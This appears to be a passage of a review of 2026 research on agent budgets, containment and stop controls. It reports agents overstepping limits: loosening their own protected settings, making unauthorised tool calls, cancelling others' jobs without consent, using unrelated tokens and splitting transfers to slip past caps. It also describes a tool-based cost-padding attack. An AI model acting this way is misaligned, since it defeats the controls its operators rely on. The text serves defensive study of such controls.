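In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested several such thresholds against attacks that run up an agent's costs. Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text unrelated to the tokens in a token bucket. Agents usually resend their history with every call, so the provider charges for old tool results again each time. An attacker who controls one of an agent's tools, such as a document search, can return pages full of padding and tell the agent to request the next page.

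If each result contains *T* tokens and the agent makes *N* calls to the model, the repeated text adds up to

*TN*(*N* − 1)/2

tokens. With results of 1,000 tokens, ten calls mean paying for 45,000 repeated tokens, and 20 calls mean paying for 190,000.

The researchers ran six versions of the attack on six families of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The 69 attack sessions for which they had prices cost $0.82 on average and at most $3.40. Nine ordinary sessions cost $0.014 on average and at most $0.025. These are small sums, but a company may run thousands of sessions a day.

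They then tested four limits, which the program running the agent checks before each call to the model. The table gives the middle of three settings.

| Limit | Stops the session when |
|---|---|
| Token budget | Input exceeds 20,000 tokens in one call or 50,000 in total |
| Growth detector | Input grows by over 10,000 tokens between calls, or by over 2,000 and more than three times the first input |
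| Call caps | The agent exceeds 5 rounds of tool calls in a row, 3 calls in one round or 15 in total |
| Cost breaker | The session has cost more than $0.10 |

When the researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks, the four limits together stopped every one at all three settings. A replay can't show how an attacker would adapt, so they also ran 25 live attack sessions. The four limits stopped 23, and the model provider's own size limit stopped the other two before the four limits took effect.

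The growth detector usually stopped the replayed attacks at the second call. Without it, the other limits took until the fourth to sixth call in most versions of the attack and let through 4 to 15 times as much. The other limits caught all six sequences designed to stay below the detector's threshold, and none of these cost more than $0.105.

A flat ceiling of 20,000 tokens, a much simpler rule, also stopped all six versions of the attack. It let through about 26% of the attack's consumption, compared with 5% for an adjusted growth detector. Neither interrupted any of 1,050 ordinary runs. A small company might reasonably choose the ceiling if its own tasks fit under it.

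The original growth detector wrongly stopped two of the 1,050 ordinary runs. The cap of five consecutive rounds interrupted all 60 tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. The researchers changed the cap to take effect only when the agent's history was also growing abnormally. The new version interrupted none of the 60 tasks and still stopped all 41 attacks. But they designed the change using those 60 tasks, so it might interrupt some tasks in a new set. The cost breaker still stopped seven of the 60.

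Another test compared two versions of the cost breaker on 24 tasks, with the other limits off. One version had a fixed limit of $0.10. The other allowed up to $0.16, but released the extra money only after the surrounding program confirmed that the agent had reached certain milestones. Agents completed 13 tasks under the fixed limit and 22 under the flexible one. The fixed limit cut off nine tasks, each of which had already reached nine of its ten milestones. Dividing total spending by completed tasks gives about $0.18 per task under the fixed limit and $0.12 under the flexible one.

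This comparison doesn't show that checking milestones helped, because the larger budget alone might explain the difference. In eight of the nine interrupted tasks, the fixed version had also run first, when the provider's lower price for cached text applied to less of the text.

Shortening the history reduces costs without stopping the agent. In separate tests, keeping all tool results in full cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising the old ones. Of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, only 2 succeeded when the program deleted old results, but 10 or 11 succeeded when it replaced them with short summaries.

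Few tools come with limits like these. The researchers examined the code of 95 public projects that use the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 17 enforced any of the four kinds of limit, and only one project limited cost. However, the maintainers of one MCP library replied that the program running the agent should limit what goes back to the model. If developers put limits there instead, many of these tools may run under limits that the researchers couldn't detect.

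### Budgets that retries cannot renew

An agent can get around a per-attempt budget by making more attempts. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a design meant to prevent this. The operator divides each task into fixed steps, and each step receives a token budget only once. Restarting or renaming a step doesn't give it a new budget.

All calls pass through a gateway, a program between the agent and everything it uses. Before a call to the model, the gateway sets aside the most that the call could cost, and it refuses the call if that amount might exceed the budget. After the call, it records the actual cost and returns the rest. A breaker that checks only past spending may let the last call go over the budget. To set the budget, the researchers took the cost of the most expensive step in each ordinary training task, chose a level that covered 95% of these tasks, and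 added a margin.

If a step runs out of money or gets stuck, the agent may try again using a shared recovery fund, which holds 10% of the task's total budget. It gets at most three such attempts in the whole task, and nothing refills the fund.

The researchers tested the design on 127 tasks, mostly customer service for airlines, shops, banks and telephone companies. The baseline was the same agent with the same list of steps but without the gateway, the budgets or the recovery fund. The table gives average results for one of their two models, Qwen3.8-Flash, with each attack at its most intense.

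| Attack | Tokens, baseline | Tokens, with gateway | Tasks completed, baseline | Tasks completed, with gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| Padding added to the history up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One tool result with 512 kilobytes of padding | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Not stated | 3 points below baseline |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

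Without an attack, the limits had no measurable downside. They saved the most tokens when a single tool result was very large. With padding in the history, the limited agent used 22.5% fewer tokens than the baseline but completed 14 percentage points fewer tasks, or about 18 fewer of the 127. The gateway still capped the tokens each attack could use, but the limited agent used 495,000 tokens per completed task, compared with about 482,000 for the baseline.

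The false errors caused little extra spending in either version, so there was little to save. On the second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the limits again saved the most, about 74%, against the enormous tool result. The limited agent completed fewer tasks than the baseline under the most intense version of each attack.

With Qwen, across all attack intensities, removing the recovery fund lowered the share of tasks completed from 58% to 21% when attackers padded the history, from 64% to 23% when they sent huge results, and from 55% to 31% when they sent false errors. A budget that just ends the task would therefore have lost much more legitimate work. The agents used less than 40% of the fund.

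The design suits routine jobs better than open-ended ones. Someone must know the steps in advance, and the gateway needs a reliable record, such as an airline's booking database, to confirm that each step is complete. The baseline had no token budget. Simply limiting the size of tool results might have achieved much of the largest saving, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

Both research groups measured the cost of using models. A wrong deletion may use very few tokens, so these results don't show how well either set of limits would protect a database.

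### Keeping limits out of the agent's reach

In both experiments, ordinary software outside the model enforced the limits. A developer could instead instruct the agent to make no more than 200 calls. This is easier, but it works only if the agent follows the instruction and counts correctly, even after some of the calls have dropped out of its history.

Studies of other rules suggest that instructions are a weak substitute for limits enforced by software. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites an experiment on agents that had access to tools they weren't supposed to use. When only the instructions restricted them, the agents made unauthorised calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the instructions lowered the rates to between 4% and 37%. When a separate program hid the forbidden tools, the rate was zero.

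In their own test, Lee and Lee tried two ways to keep protected data from a model. The data reached the model in all 105 cases when instructions stated the data-protection rule, and in none when software applied the rule to the tool calls. The setup partly guaranteed this difference, because an instruction can affect only what a model does with data it has already received. The software also protected only the fields someone had named, and sensitive values elsewhere reached the model in all seven cases tested.

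Limits in a settings file are also weak if the agent can edit the file. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, studied agents with a tool for changing their own settings, including some that restrict where they can write and who can contact them. No attacker was involved. With no protection, one OpenAI model loosened a protected setting in 25 of 72 trials, often because this was the quickest way to do what the user had asked.

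Written prohibitions helped only when they matched the wording of the request. A prohibition that named the settings worked when users named them too, but not when users only described what they wanted. A prohibition that described the forbidden effects failed when users named the settings. Using both lowered the number of loosened settings from 12 to 4 in 36 trials. A check inside the settings tool worked better, blocking all 65 of the models' attempts to change a protected setting in 167 trials.

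That check covers only one tool, and an agent that can run general commands could edit the file directly. The limit therefore has to be somewhere the agent's credentials don't give it access. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes that every control should still work if an attacker has taken over the agent completely. One way is to enforce rules in the receiving system as well as in a gateway, so that an agent with a stolen credential can't avoid them by bypassing the gateway. The paper gives no measurements for this proposal.

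Recording the 65 attempts was also important. In an earlier test of a different safeguard, Hossain and Mahmud showed models six hostile web pages. No harmful action went through because the models attempted none, so the safeguard was never used. A test of a rate limit can mislead in the same way unless someone checks that the limit refused a call.

### Quotas for each agent and resources they share

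Per-agent limits may fail to protect a shared resource, even if no agent can change them. Suppose 16 agents share a budget of a million tokens a night, and each has a quota of 100,000. Their quotas total 1.6 million, so the budget can run out while every agent is within its quota. The problem grows with the number of agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database while reproducing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If each of 1,000 agents could send ten requests a second, a database could receive 10,000 a second.

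Microsoft's toolkit deals with this by adding a token bucket shared by the whole group. By default, each agent may send ten requests a second to a service, but all of them together may send only 100, and each request needs a token from both buckets. The shared limit protects the service from overload but doesn't prioritize requests, so ten busy agents can use the entire allowance while an eleventh with more urgent work waits.

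Dividing the million-token budget equally among the 16 agents would keep their total within the limit, but each agent would get only 62,500 tokens. None could finish a job that needs 100,000, and tokens assigned to an idle agent would go unused.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well agents share a budget when nobody divides it for them. In each of 25 scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs of differing value to run overnight, and their shared token budget was too small to complete them all. Either one agent served all the researchers, or each researcher had their own agent and the agents could message one another. The score was the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

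With Claude Opus 5, the single agent reached 64% and the separate agents 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Separate agents that couldn't communicate reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. A cap on total spending kept every case within budget, but the agents missed much of the potential value.

Larger teams did worse partly because many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. If the same happened under equal quotas, about 90% of the budget would go unused. Low scores in larger teams were even more closely associated with budget used on jobs that never finished. Equal quotas could make this worse by giving each agent enough to start a large job but not to finish it.

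Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, perhaps because it freed tokens for more valuable work, though the affected researchers might have disagreed that the other work was more valuable. A quota on an agent's own usage doesn't prevent this interference, so the system would also need a rule about who may cancel whose jobs.

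Paliskara and colleagues gave the Claude teams a leader, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. This improved the results at every team size. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

An agreed order of priority seems to have been what helped. In a related test, four agents each had to get a software fix tested and merged before a deadline, using one or two shared test machines. The teams delivered about 80% of the best possible value. This rose to 97% when a leader and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the leader dropped the least important fix at the start. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a leader.

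## Stopping an error that other agents have already read

Quotas and budgets limit how much each agent does, but an agent needs only one message to pass a wrong date or price to another. Once other agents have read the error, stopping its source no longer contains it. Stopping every agent would contain it, but would also discard work that the error didn't affect.

### How far one error spreads

*From Spark to Fire* describes a test of six common multi-agent frameworks. The researchers seeded the first agent's instructions with an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually repeated the notice or relied on it, even in some teams with a reviewer.

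In two frameworks where a central agent hands out the work, an error that began with the central agent spread to all the others. When the error began with a worker, the infection rate was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

Yu and colleagues found that a factual error in the input shared by all agents lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points, probably because the other agents still had the correct input.

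Errors may also outlast their source. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told agents how many of their ten peers believed a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. An agent became more likely than not to accept a plausible forecast when three expert peers endorsed it. With unreliable peers, the threshold was between nine and ten. The chance of adopting an error therefore rises with the number of peers who repeat it, whereas the simple formula for R assumes a constant *p*.

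The researchers then simulated groups of 30 agents, some of which never gave up the belief. It took many of these permanent believers to win over a group. But once everyone agreed, the belief survived even after the researchers removed all the permanent believers. The agents were small models that gave one-word answers and had no way to check the forecast, so better-equipped agents may recover more easily.

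### Airlock's permissions and reading record

In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) tested a system that tries to stop only what an error has reached. Airlock draws a boundary after an alert, unlike a network partition, which has its boundaries set in advance.

Airlock arranges tasks in a tree. When an agent hands part of its job to another agent, the new task gets only the permissions that the parent task has and that the administrator allows for the second agent. For example, a task that may control only the lamps in one room can't create a task that unlocks the front door. Each task also has a deadline and a quota. Agents never hold device passwords. A program on each host checks every action and passes it on.

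Permissions don't stop an agent from using a wrong value in a permitted action, and agents often read files from other branches of the tree. Airlock therefore also records which task read which output. If an output is faulty, Airlock marks every task that read it as affected, then every task that read the later outputs of those tasks, and so on. A task that read an agent's work before the error reached that agent stays unmarked. Successive turns of a conversation count as linked because they share memory. Unless a task declares which inputs it used, Airlock assumes it used everything it received.

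### From an alert to a cut

Suppose a planning agent gives a household assistant a schedule with a wrong entry, and an alert identifies the schedule as faulty. A central controller follows the reading record forward from the schedule to find every affected task. It looks at running tasks, unread messages and pending actions, and ignores finished work, which it can't undo.

By default, Airlock quarantines everything it finds. It pauses the affected tasks, blocks anything they try to send and holds their outputs. This requires no further calculation, but the assistant stops answering questions, even those unrelated to the schedule.

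The alternative leaves affected agents running and blocks only the routes from them to actions that an administrator has marked for protection, such as device commands. Each possible block has a weight, which is an estimate of how much healthy work it would stop. The controller looks for the minimum cut, the set of blocks that closes every route with the lowest total weight.

In a small example, the assistant can switch on a lamp directly. It has also written a note for a second agent, which controls the heating and hasn't read the note yet. The example assigns a penalty of 10 to pausing the assistant, 1 to withdrawing its lamp permission, 3 to holding the note and 2 to withdrawing the second agent's heating permission.

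| Blocks | Routes left open | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the lamp permission | Heating | 1 |
| Withdraw the lamp and heating permissions | None | 3 |
| Withdraw the lamp permission and hold the note | None | 4 |
| Pause the assistant and hold the note | None | 13 |

The minimum cut has a weight of 3. But if the heating controller is on a slow host, the order to withdraw its permission might arrive after the second agent has acted. Airlock doesn't count a block that it predicts will arrive too late, so it would then select the cut with a weight of 4.

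Each host keeps its own journal, so the controller's information is always slightly out of date. Airlock therefore adds temporary holds around the affected agents and waits until every relevant host has confirmed the blocks and sent its journal up to that moment. The controller then recalculates the cut and lifts the holds it no longer needs. Zhan and colleagues prove that no faulty protected action can get through after this confirmation if the system's assumptions are true. When they left out some of the temporary holds in a simplified model, faulty actions got through in 31 of 400 runs.

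### The smart-home tests

The researchers first tested a smart-home service much like this example. An assistant answered a request every two seconds on average, and 30% of the requests involved a desk lamp. A separate automation agent operated two other devices every five seconds without using the schedule.

A late alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, the error had affected 15 of the service's 81 tasks, and seven faulty lamp commands had gone through. Another 13 faulty commands were still preventable, and the first was due 7.6 seconds later. Deleting queued commands would have stopped few of these, because the assistant had not yet issued most of them. In the researchers' other workflows, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions when the alert arrived.

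The table shows averages over five runs of what happened after the late alert.

| Response | Faulty lamp commands | Answers affected by the error | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

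Rejecting the source had no effect because the assistant had already read the schedule. Airlock's quarantine did no better than stopping the team, since the error had not spread beyond that team. The minimum cut protected the lamp but let the assistant keep giving people wrong answers, because the researchers had not marked answers for protection. If someone acts on a wrong answer, the error spreads outside the system.

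The default cost settings count a wrong answer as useful work that the cut should try to preserve. In a simulation where the researchers gave affected answers no value, the cut stopped the assistant from reading the schedule in all 120 runs with an early alert, and the assistant gave no wrong answers.

With an early alert on the real system, rejecting the source was the best response. The rejection took effect before the assistant's first reading in all five runs, so all 45 answers were correct and no faulty lamp command got through. Airlock was fast enough in only one run of five with either method, for an average of nine correct answers, but it still blocked every faulty lamp command.

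A second test used language models and real lamps. Agents used a shared calendar to prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby, and the researchers corrupted one booking in it. The researchers tested five models, including GPT 6.1 sol, Gemini 4 and Opus 5.5, as well as one mixture of two models. In every run with a corrupted booking, the agent that read it treated it as correct. After the alerts, the agents carried out 135 wrong lamp commands and announcements without containment, and none with Airlock.

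The minimum cut clearly outperformed quarantine here. When the error began with the main planner, quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the cut let the assistant answer five correctly. When the error affected only one room, the agents in the other rooms completed all 20 of their scheduled lamp commands.

The researchers also compared Airlock's records with the lamps' own history. All 1,870 changes to the lamps matched a command that Airlock had let through, and none of the 704 commands it had held changed a lamp.

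### Results across other workflows

The main tests used seven workflows, each with seven agents running scripted plans with planted faults. The researchers compared Airlock with simpler rules and with the stop controls in A2A, a protocol that lets agents exchange tasks, and LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. A run counted as clean if no faulty protected action occurred after the alert.

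| Response | Clean runs | Healthy work kept, median |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent's tasks | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 of 54 | 99% |
| Stop all later tasks in the plan | 54 of 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 of 54 | 65% |
| Hold only the affected data and actions | 54 of 54 | 94% |
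| Airlock, quarantine | 54 of 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 54 of 54 | 100% |

Stopping the team had worked in the smart home, but it failed in most of these runs because the error had spread to other teams. With LangGraph's checkpoints, agents eventually finished the work that the error hadn't affected, but they had to redo much of it. Across the tests, they repeated 25 actions on outside systems, which would be a serious problem if those actions were payments.

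Most of the benefit seems to come from the reading record rather than the minimum cut. Holding only the affected data and actions, without pausing any agent or calculating a cut, also made every run clean. It kept 94% of healthy work and needed a median of seven control messages, against 26.5 for the cut. Both methods contained all 12 faults in which affected agents kept starting new work, although the researchers had predicted that the cut would contain more of them.

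The gap between quarantine and the cut is also less certain than the medians suggest. Over 48 matched runs, the cut kept 4.3 percentage points more healthy work on average, but the uncertainty range included zero. The cut had a clear advantage when affected agents constantly took unplanned actions and created tasks. In ten such runs, it kept all the healthy work, compared with 54% for quarantine. The researchers didn't try the simpler method under those conditions.

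### The race between a stop and the next action

In the main tests, Airlock confirmed containment in a median of 0.18 seconds, and within 0.55 seconds in 90% of runs. An agent making about 4.2 calls a second, the pace of the ledger loop, would make two or three calls in 0.55 seconds. The slowest 1% of control commands to the busiest host took about 2.3 seconds or more.

When the researchers added four seconds of delay to control commands, the median time to confirmation rose to 6.17 seconds, enough time for about 26 calls at the same pace. The minimum cut still prevented every faulty action after the alert. A version that ignored deadlines failed in one of 12 runs because it relied on a block that arrived after the action it was meant to stop.

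Larger groups had a different delay, in getting journals to the controller. With 63 agents spread over 16 to 63 simulated hosts, a host typically still confirmed a command within about 0.04 seconds. But the journals arrived so slowly that, with 63 hosts, the controller's information was about a minute old. Airlock did not confirm containment in any of the 22 runs, but it reported the outcome as unknown instead of claiming success. Only one run was clean, and the other 21 let through a total of 79 faulty actions. Zhan and colleagues put the prototype's practical limit at roughly ten agents on three hosts.

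A stop command can also arrive in time and still fail. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled, often because the tool was already running in a separate thread.

Approval pauses had a similar gap in the five frameworks that offer them. Suppose that in one step an agent requests a refund, which needs approval, and an email telling the customer about it. The framework holds the refund but sends the email, so the customer may read about a refund that a person then rejects. In live tests designed to allow this, an action like the email went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more realistic customer-service tasks, models made changes one at a time, so the gap rarely mattered. Khan's remedy, a separate gate that every action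 must pass through, blocked every failure in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that an agent's action can still take effect after a service has confirmed the cancellation, the agent's password has stopped working and its process has ended. Another service may still hold a queued message that will trigger the action. In a small scripted test, a late action took effect in all three runs that relied on cancellation or withdrawn authority alone, but failed in all four runs where the receiving service also had a block. Zhu and Wang recommend reporting a stop as complete, incomplete or unknown, and never treating a timeout as proof that work has stopped.

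### What Airlock assumes

In the main tests, the researchers supplied an alert that correctly identified the faulty output. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limit, typically in about 0.2 seconds. They can't detect a wrong booking that an agent uses within its permissions.

An alert may also identify only a symptom. In all 36 tests of this kind, Airlock ranked the symptom as the most likely source and the true source second. Starting from the symptom produced clean runs in 27 tests. It failed in the other nine, which were all the tests of a workflow where the true source had also sent the error down other branches.

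Zhan and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 incident as an example of the problem, but OpenAI's agents worked around restrictions, and Airlock assumes that agents don't try to evade it. Airlock also requires every message, file and outside action to pass through its own programs. If two agents share a folder that it doesn't monitor, an error can pass between them without appearing in the record.

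The record can also include too much, because an agent can read something without relying on it. In a trial where three coding agents revised a document, an agent read outdated text three times, and Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board as affected. It also marked agents that read the faulty text to correct it. Airlock was only observing in this trial, but in normal operation it might have delayed the repair.

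Containment doesn't correct errors already in an agent's memory. In all 55 smart-home runs with a late alert, the assistant had already stored the wrong schedule, so it gave no correct answers afterwards, whatever the response to the alert.

With monitoring, passing a task between agents took 0.17 to 0.84 seconds, compared with at most 0.05 seconds under A2A. Complete workflows took between 8.5% less and 8.5% more time than under A2A, because agents spent most of their time on the tasks themselves.

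### Why agents in teams check less

If Airlock's detectors can't recognise a wrong value, an agent that notices it could raise the alert. But *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are less likely to look for such problems when they work in a team.

In the main test, either one agent or a team of nine wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The team had a manager, who divided the program into eight parts, and a coder for each part. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 patients, at an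 average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. A program that met the cost target could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the cases.

Teams chose lower safety than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's gap on one task doesn't predict its gap on another.

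The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on one part, so teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data or discover that it missed patients. Teams that did discover this were less likely to fix it. The table shows how many more cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged across models, and how much of that gain remained after the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs.

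| Arrangement | Gain, percentage points | Gain remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

These three behaviours statistically explain 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. That figure may be too high because the model that labelled the behaviours knew how well each program had performed. The explanation was much weaker for the news task, where it held consistently for only one of the five models. All the models were Anthropic's.

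The safety lead was one of the coders, responsible for the whole program and permitted to change any file. Giving every coder responsibility for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The gain from the group chat could have been due to chance.

The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, barely changed how often teams tested the program. Instead, it seems to have made the coders more cautious in their own parts, which may be why it worked best alongside a lead. Together, the document and the lead brought sepsis teams up to the level of single agents with every model, and nearly did so on the news task with every model except Opus 4.6. However, a lead who can change every file has some of the reach of the central agents in *From Spark to Fire*, so the lead's mistakes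 could spread further than another coder's.

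## Which traffic controls suit agents, and how to set the limits

Traffic controls in mail, computer networks, telephone exchanges and cloud services each depend on some feature of the traffic. A hop limit works on the Internet because a packet can't reset its own counter. A telephone exchange can safely refuse a call because the refusal leaves nothing half done. Agent traffic has only some of these features, so most of the controls need changes before they suit agents.

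| Control | What it assumes | Do agents fit? | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach cap | Each target matters about equally | Often for email, rarely for payments or deletions | Count the money or records at risk, and expand groups before counting |
| Loop mark | Every program keeps the mark and checks it | Not reliably, because an agent may rewrite a message without it | Have software outside the model attach and check the mark |
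| Hop limit | Chains may be long but branch little | No, since one agent can start many others | Divide one allowance among the branches |
| Partition | Faults cross only at the boundary | Not if agents share storage, credentials or a model | Separate these too, and check whatever crosses |
| Refusal at the source | A refused sender gives up or tries the same route again | No, since an agent may find another route | Repeat the check at the receiving system |
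| Adaptive throttling | Trouble shows up as load | Only for some faults | Add signs of harm, such as refused or reversed actions, and keep a fixed ceiling |
| Circuit breaker | Failures are visible and a trial call is harmless | Often not, since a wrong action can return "success" | Check results, and restart with a read-only action or after a person's review |
| Cells | Copies fail separately | Not if they run the same model and instructions | Put a shared limit over all cells, and update one cell at a time |

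Hop limits need the largest change. If each agent may pass a task to two others, and each task may travel ten hops, the tree can contain 2,047 tasks. If the first task instead starts with 100 credits, each action uses one, and each agent must divide its remaining credits among the tasks it starts, the whole tree can't exceed 100 actions however it branches. A gateway, rather than the agents, has to track the credits.

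Adaptive throttling can make things worse. A throttle that admits more work while the receiving system keeps up would let an agent delete faster and faster, since deletions are usually quick to process.

### Harm varies from one action to the next

Telephone calls can share one limit because each takes up a similar amount of an exchange's capacity, but an agent can use the same tool to do something harmless or disastrous. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. An operator may let an agent change how many copies of a program are running. Going from three copies to four does little harm, but going to zero switches the service off. The proposed rule therefore checks the number of copies requested as well as the tool, and refuses zero.

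Such a rule works when someone can identify the dangerous value in advance. Payments usually have no single dangerous value, so a limit on them has to apply to the total amount paid. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends a lower ceiling per action for an agent that acts alone than for one that drafts actions for a person to confirm. It also warns that many actions below the ceiling can add up to a large loss.

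### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stockbrokers faced this problem before AI agents existed. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule for brokers whose computers send orders directly to stock exchanges. The rule is meant partly to limit the broker's financial exposure, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). As published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it requires brokers to reject apparent duplicates, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must keep direct control of the financial checks, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

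The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. This function divided a customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped once it had traded the full amount. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the traded shares and had not retested the function, so it kept sending orders.

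The faulty function turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of each order would have stopped very few. A cap on the number of orders might have helped, but it would have had to be very high because the same system normally handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares.

A limit on value would have taken effect much sooner. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. If these positions had grown steadily, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held them, but had not connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. A monitoring program showed the positions only after each trade, didn't show the limits, and fell behind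 when volume was high. Senior staff noticed the account growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell why.

Knight's position limits also left out orders it had sent that had not yet traded. Limits on an agent's payments should therefore count pending payments as well as completed ones.

The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it. A customer's order specifies a number of shares, so trading more than that number is always an error. Many agent tasks have a similar built-in limit. For example, refunds shouldn't exceed what customers paid, and an agent asked to correct 30 records shouldn't change 31.

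Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying most of the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied. The review mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended and did not consider what would happen if the order system malfunctioned.

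### A shared budget for losses

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a similar limit in a simulation of fifty purchasing agents working for one company. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000 at a limited rate, and the company would accept at most $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A price alert then briefly made every agent 100 times more likely to buy.

Every order was within its agent's limits, but the total loss exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times that limit. Separate limits were enough for ten agents. With 1,000 agents, the average loss was 48 times the company's limit.

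Mohammadi then added a shared ledger that charged each order against the $250,000 before the agent could place it. The charge was 52% of the order's value, because in 95% of cases the company would lose no more than that. No run went over the limit. Actual losses averaged only 25% of an order's value, though, so about half of the company's tolerance went unused, and the ledger allowed only 14% of the purchases that the alert prompted.

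A circuit breaker that stopped all the agents once losses reached $250,000 did nearly as well when it detected losses instantly, with losses ending at 1.03 times the limit. When detection was delayed by the length of the buying surge, losses reached 2.2 times the limit, almost as much as without the breaker.

The ledger works well only if its prices are accurate. When it charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When it charged four times the correct amount, agents could carry out only 5% of their purchases by value. In another test, the surge also cut the share of money the company could recover, from 75% to 25%. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed money left.

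Operators notice when the ledger charges too much for an action, because work stops, but they may not notice when it charges too little until the money is gone. Mohammadi therefore has a trusted registry, rather than the agent, classify each action, and charges unrecognised actions the highest matching price. Well-set prices can let agents do more business. With a mix of refundable and final purchases, the ledger allowed 1.8 times as much as a cap that charged every purchase at its full value.

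### A refused agent may try another route

Unlike a phone caller, who usually redials the same number after a busy signal, an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another tool, another credential or a smaller action that passes the check. For example, the agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file, and OpenAI's agents started a new message board after the first one disappeared.

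Agents can easily get around a per-action limit by splitting a large action into smaller ones. In one of Mohammadi's tests, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into parts small enough to pass the individual caps, and all of it went through. With the shared ledger, $459,000 went through, however finely they split the transfer. Also capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced this to $200,000.

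Refusing requests near their source, as telephone companies did, still saves work. But the program that runs an agent can control only the routes its developers know about, so the receiving system also has to count requests from every route. Otherwise an agent could use up one allowance through the official tool and another through the command line.

The content of the refusal may also matter, because an agent that receives only an error code could reasonably treat it as a fault to work around. The refusal could include a note that the limit is deliberate, the time it will reset, and a contact for exceptions. Adding this information takes almost no effort, although an agent can ignore it.

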